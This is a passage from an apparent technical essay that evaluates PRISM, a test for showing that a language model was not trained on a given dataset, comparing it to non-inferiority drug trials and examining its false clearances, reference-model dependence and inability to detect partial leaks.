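As the last column of the table shows, the main weakness of the reversed test is that its protection against small samples depends on $d$, which the auditor has borrowed from another experiment. Non-inferiority drug trials have the same problem. They usually have no placebo group, so researchers have to assume that the old drug worked as well as it did in past trials. If it had no effect this time, a useless new drug would look just as good. FDA regulations have warned since 1985 that similar results may mean that both drugs were effective or that neither was,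 and they ask researchers to assess whether the study could have detected a difference, an ability the FDA calls *assay sensitivity*.

Sloppy work has the same effect. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial with randomization so flawed that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. The groups would have similar results, and researchers would very probably declare the new drug non-inferior. In an audit, this would happen if the comparison documents were also in the training data, for example because the developer had collected text from after its stated cutoff date. Both groups of documents would then score higher, and the difference between them would shrink.

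The FDA notes that adding a placebo group lets researchers judge whether a trial could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one. The diluted positive control described earlier would similarly let auditors judge whether a membership test could have told an included document from an excluded one.

Machine learning researchers have made little use of equivalence tests. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applies them to *unlearning*, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, and says that earlier unlearning papers appear to have judged similarity by inspection. It tests whether different methods for making an image classifier forget a class give results within 5 percentage points of each other. For one noisy measure on a larger image collection, it reports that a conclusive test would have needed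 about 40 classes, but the researchers had only ten.

### How PRISM works

Shetty and colleagues, whose retest of dataset inference showed that a high p-value can easily mislead, built PRISM, a test to detect that a model was *not* trained on a dataset. They say they know of no earlier method that explicitly addresses this problem. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes an earlier form of "non-membership inference". That method needs access to the model's internals, while PRISM needs only the probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary.

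The auditor starts with the suspect dataset, the model under test (the *target*), and a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset. For each model, the auditor first computes every document's Min-K%++ score and ranks the documents by score. Roughly the same documents should be difficult for two capable models that have not trained on them. Training on the documents changes a model's ranking, because the documents that were hardest for it become easier and move down.

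Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For their retest, Shetty and colleagues continued training Pythia-410m on text that included the suspect datasets. The correlation between its ranking of a set of arXiv documents and that of the larger Pythia-1b was 0.82 before this training and 0.45 after it.

A low correlation alone does not show that the target trained on the data, because models also disagree for other reasons. On a set of Enron emails, Pythia-410m and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia had a correlation of only 0.44, although neither had trained on them. The auditor therefore needs to know how the target would behave if it had trained on the dataset, but an outsider can't produce that counterfactual. PRISM builds a substitute called the *distilled reference*.

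The second step is to train a copy of the reference model on the suspect dataset, for a single pass, while also teaching it to imitate the target. The loss it minimizes is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}$$

CE is the ordinary training loss on the documents' actual tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's predictions are from the target's. The weight on imitation is $\lambda$, and $\tau$ smooths both models' predictions before the comparison. Shetty and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\tau = 2$.

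The third step is to compare two correlations. Let $\rho_{RT}$ be the correlation between the reference and the target, and $\rho_{DT}$ the correlation between the distilled reference and the target:

$$\hat\Delta = \rho_{RT} - \rho_{DT}$$

A positive $\hat\Delta$ means that the target ranks the documents more like the model that did not train on them than the model that did, which PRISM counts as evidence of exclusion. On PubMed documents, the original Pythia-410m's ranking had a correlation of 0.836 with the first model's and 0.420 with the second's, a difference of +0.416. After continued training, the correlations were 0.328 and 0.590, a difference of −0.262.

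The last step is a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much the result depends on the particular documents in the dataset. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the dataset, with replacement, so that some documents appear twice and others not at all. The auditor recomputes the difference and repeats this 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero or negative, and the p-value is

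$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of samples with a difference of 0 or less}}{10{,}001}$$

If $p$ is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the developer did not train on the dataset. The smallest possible value is about 0.0001.

### What PRISM got right

Shetty and colleagues used PRISM to test four Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on eight datasets of 359 to 990 short documents each. None of the models had trained on any of the datasets, and PRISM correctly classified all eight as excluded for every model, with p-values of 0.0002 or lower. The reference model for the Reddit data was OLMo-1b, which comes from a different family, so PRISM does not always need a reference closely related to the target model. When they switched the roles and tested OLMo-1b against four Pythia references, PRISM again classified the Reddit data as excluded every time.

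The next table gives the results for Pythia-410m after continued training on one part of each dataset, with the other part held out.

| Dataset | Difference in correlations, part used in training | p-value, part used in training | p-value, part held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | −0.26 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| Freelaw (legal texts) | −0.08 | 0.982 | 0.0001 |
| Reddit | −0.04 | 0.817 | 0.03 |
| Hacker News | +0.02 | 0.354 | 0.01 |
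| Common Crawl | +0.02 | 0.302 | 0.02 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | +0.05 | 0.162 | 0.0001 |
| arXiv | +0.05 | 0.113 | 0.0001 |
| Enron emails | +0.08 | 0.128 | 0.0001 |

PRISM wrongly cleared none of the eight parts that the model had trained on, and it correctly cleared seven of the eight held-out parts. The result for the eighth, PubMed, was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.84. The held-out p-values for PubMed, Hacker News, Common Crawl and Reddit are higher than those for the original Pythia models, perhaps because continued training on other text changes how a model ranks documents it has never trained on.

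PRISM compares different models on the same documents, so it does not need matched non-members, which are hard to find for filtered material. It also needs few documents. Its p-values on datasets that the target model had not trained on stayed stable down to about 150 documents.

Ranking the documents also mattered. The researchers tried a simpler test that compared average Min-K%++ scores under the target and the distilled reference. It wrongly classified all eight datasets the model had trained on as excluded, with p-values of 0.00003 or lower.

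### When PRISM cleared data the model had trained on

PRISM's results depend on the choice of reference model. Shetty and colleagues repeated the test on four of the datasets using smaller reference models from the Pythia family. The table gives the p-values for the model that was trained on all four datasets, so every value below 0.05 is a false clearance.

| Reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | arXiv | Common Crawl |
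|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-1b | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

With either of the smaller references, PRISM wrongly cleared three of the four datasets. The paper attributes this to the small models' limited capacity and recommends using a large enough reference. Its conclusion that PRISM does not falsely rule out training data therefore holds only for the main reference models. An auditor of a leading commercial model would almost certainly have a reference much smaller than the target. PRISM did correctly clear datasets that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia had not trained on, using a reference about 17 times smaller. Nobody has published a test of whether PRISM falsely clears data that a large model did train on.

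Even with Pythia-1b, which had no false clearances, five of the eight datasets used in training have a positive difference, so they lean towards clearance. These differences are small enough to be chance, but if they are real, testing more documents would turn them into false clearances. The arXiv result came from 500 documents. If its difference stayed at 0.05 with 1,000 documents, the p-value would fall below 0.05 slightly more than half the time.

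The researchers also chose PRISM's settings using a model that had trained on the data. They adjusted $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on a separate Wikipedia dataset until the difference was positive for the original Pythia-410m and clearly negative for the version with continued training. For the trained version, the difference was −0.1 with $\lambda$ at 0.6, which they judged too close to falsely clearing the model, and −0.25 with $\lambda$ at 0.7. Of the eight test datasets, only PubMed produced a difference that large. An auditor of a commercial model has no trained version to tune on and has to assume that settings from a 410-million-parameter model suit a far larger one.

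### What the p-value leaves out

In a proper non-inferiority trial, a small p-value means that a drug as bad as the margin would rarely have produced such good results. By analogy, a small p-value from PRISM should mean that a model trained on the dataset would rarely have passed. But PRISM's null hypothesis is that the difference between two correlations is zero or negative, which stands in for the hypothesis that the developer trained on the dataset. The two hypotheses are equivalent only if training always makes the target resemble the distilled reference at least as much as the original one, and the five positive differences make that doubtful.

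The bootstrap cannot detect this problem because it resamples documents and keeps the three models fixed. It shows whether the difference would persist with other documents of the same kind, but not how it would vary if the developer retrained the target, or if the auditor picked another reference or trained another distilled copy. With the three references in the last table, six of the 12 tests gave a false clearance at the 0.05 level. If the p-values measured the risk of false clearance, the expected number would be at most 0.6. The 12 tests are not independent because they share one target, but the Common Crawl p-value of 0.0004 is hard to attribute to chance.

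PRISM could fail more seriously if training leaves only a faint trace. The distilled reference has just trained on the suspect documents, so its trace is fresh. A target that trained on them once, long before the end of pretraining, may retain so little of the trace that it ranks them almost exactly as a model that never trained on them would. PRISM would then find that the target resembles the original reference and wrongly conclude that the documents were excluded. This error is more likely when a model retains less of its training data, so PRISM lacks assay sensitivity in the cases where ordinary membership tests are weakest.

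The trace in the published experiment was probably relatively strong. Each training batch contained 40 sequences of 512 tokens, so one document made up about a fortieth of the text used for an update. In the KTH experiment, each chunk was one of 512 in its batch. This comparison is rough, and the learning rates may also differ. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that continued training only approximates full pretraining and that longer runs may change their results.

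### A filter that leaks

PRISM assumes that the developer trained on the whole dataset or none of it, and its creators say that it can't handle partial use. A calculation shows what this means for a filter. For $n$ documents, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $r_i$ is the difference between document $i$'s two ranks. Suppose that 20 of an auditor's 1,000 documents leaked and that training moved each of them 250 places in the target's ranking, in directions unrelated to the existing differences. The correlation with the reference would fall by only about 0.008. In the experiments on models that had not trained on the data, the smallest difference between the two correlations was 0.21. PRISM would therefore clear the dataset, probably with the lowest p-value it can give.

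PRISM sets its margin at the whole effect, the larger kind of margin used in drug trials. At best, its p-value is evidence against training on the full collection, and the published results don't show how large a leak has to be before PRISM stops clearing a dataset. An auditor could try to set a smaller $f_0$ by training the distilled reference on a random 2% of the documents. But for a dataset of 500 documents, the effect would then be a few times smaller than the sampling error, and by the same rough calculation a reliable test would need tens of thousands of documents.

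Duplicate copies complicate the assumption further. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts how often sentences occur in the public training data of Pythia and OLMo 2, and treats membership as a dose instead of a yes-or-no property. A filter that removes nine of ten copies of a document lowers the dose without excluding the document, and PRISM cannot represent this partial removal.

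### Finding a clean reference model

PRISM also requires a reference model that did not train on the suspect documents. Shetty and colleagues suggest choosing an open model whose training data ends before the documents were published. They accept that this limits PRISM to data released after open models became widely available. For example, Pythia's training data ends around January 2021, so Pythia can serve as the reference for a virology paper from 2024. Dates can't show that a model's developer left out a paper from 2005, because that paper is older than every large language model.

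For older papers, the auditor needs a model with public training data and has to search that data for each document. EleutherAI's strongly filtered model is the obvious candidate, but it may be a poor match for some targets. PRISM relies on both models ranking texts similarly by difficulty, and most of its published tests compared Pythia models trained on nearly the same data. A model trained on almost no hazardous biology may rank virology papers very differently from a target whose developer removed only the most dangerous ones. If so, the result would more likely be inconclusive than a false clearance, but nobody appears to have tested this.

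If an auditor uses a model that PRISM has cleared as the clean reference for the next audit, errors can build up. Drug researchers call this problem *biocreep*. Axelsson explains that if drug B is non-inferior to drug A and drug C is non-inferior to B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. Similarly, a reference that had trained on a few of the documents would pass that error on to the next audit.

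The distilled reference also poses a risk. To build it, the auditor has to train a model on the documents that the developer filtered out, then keep that model secure or delete it after the audit.
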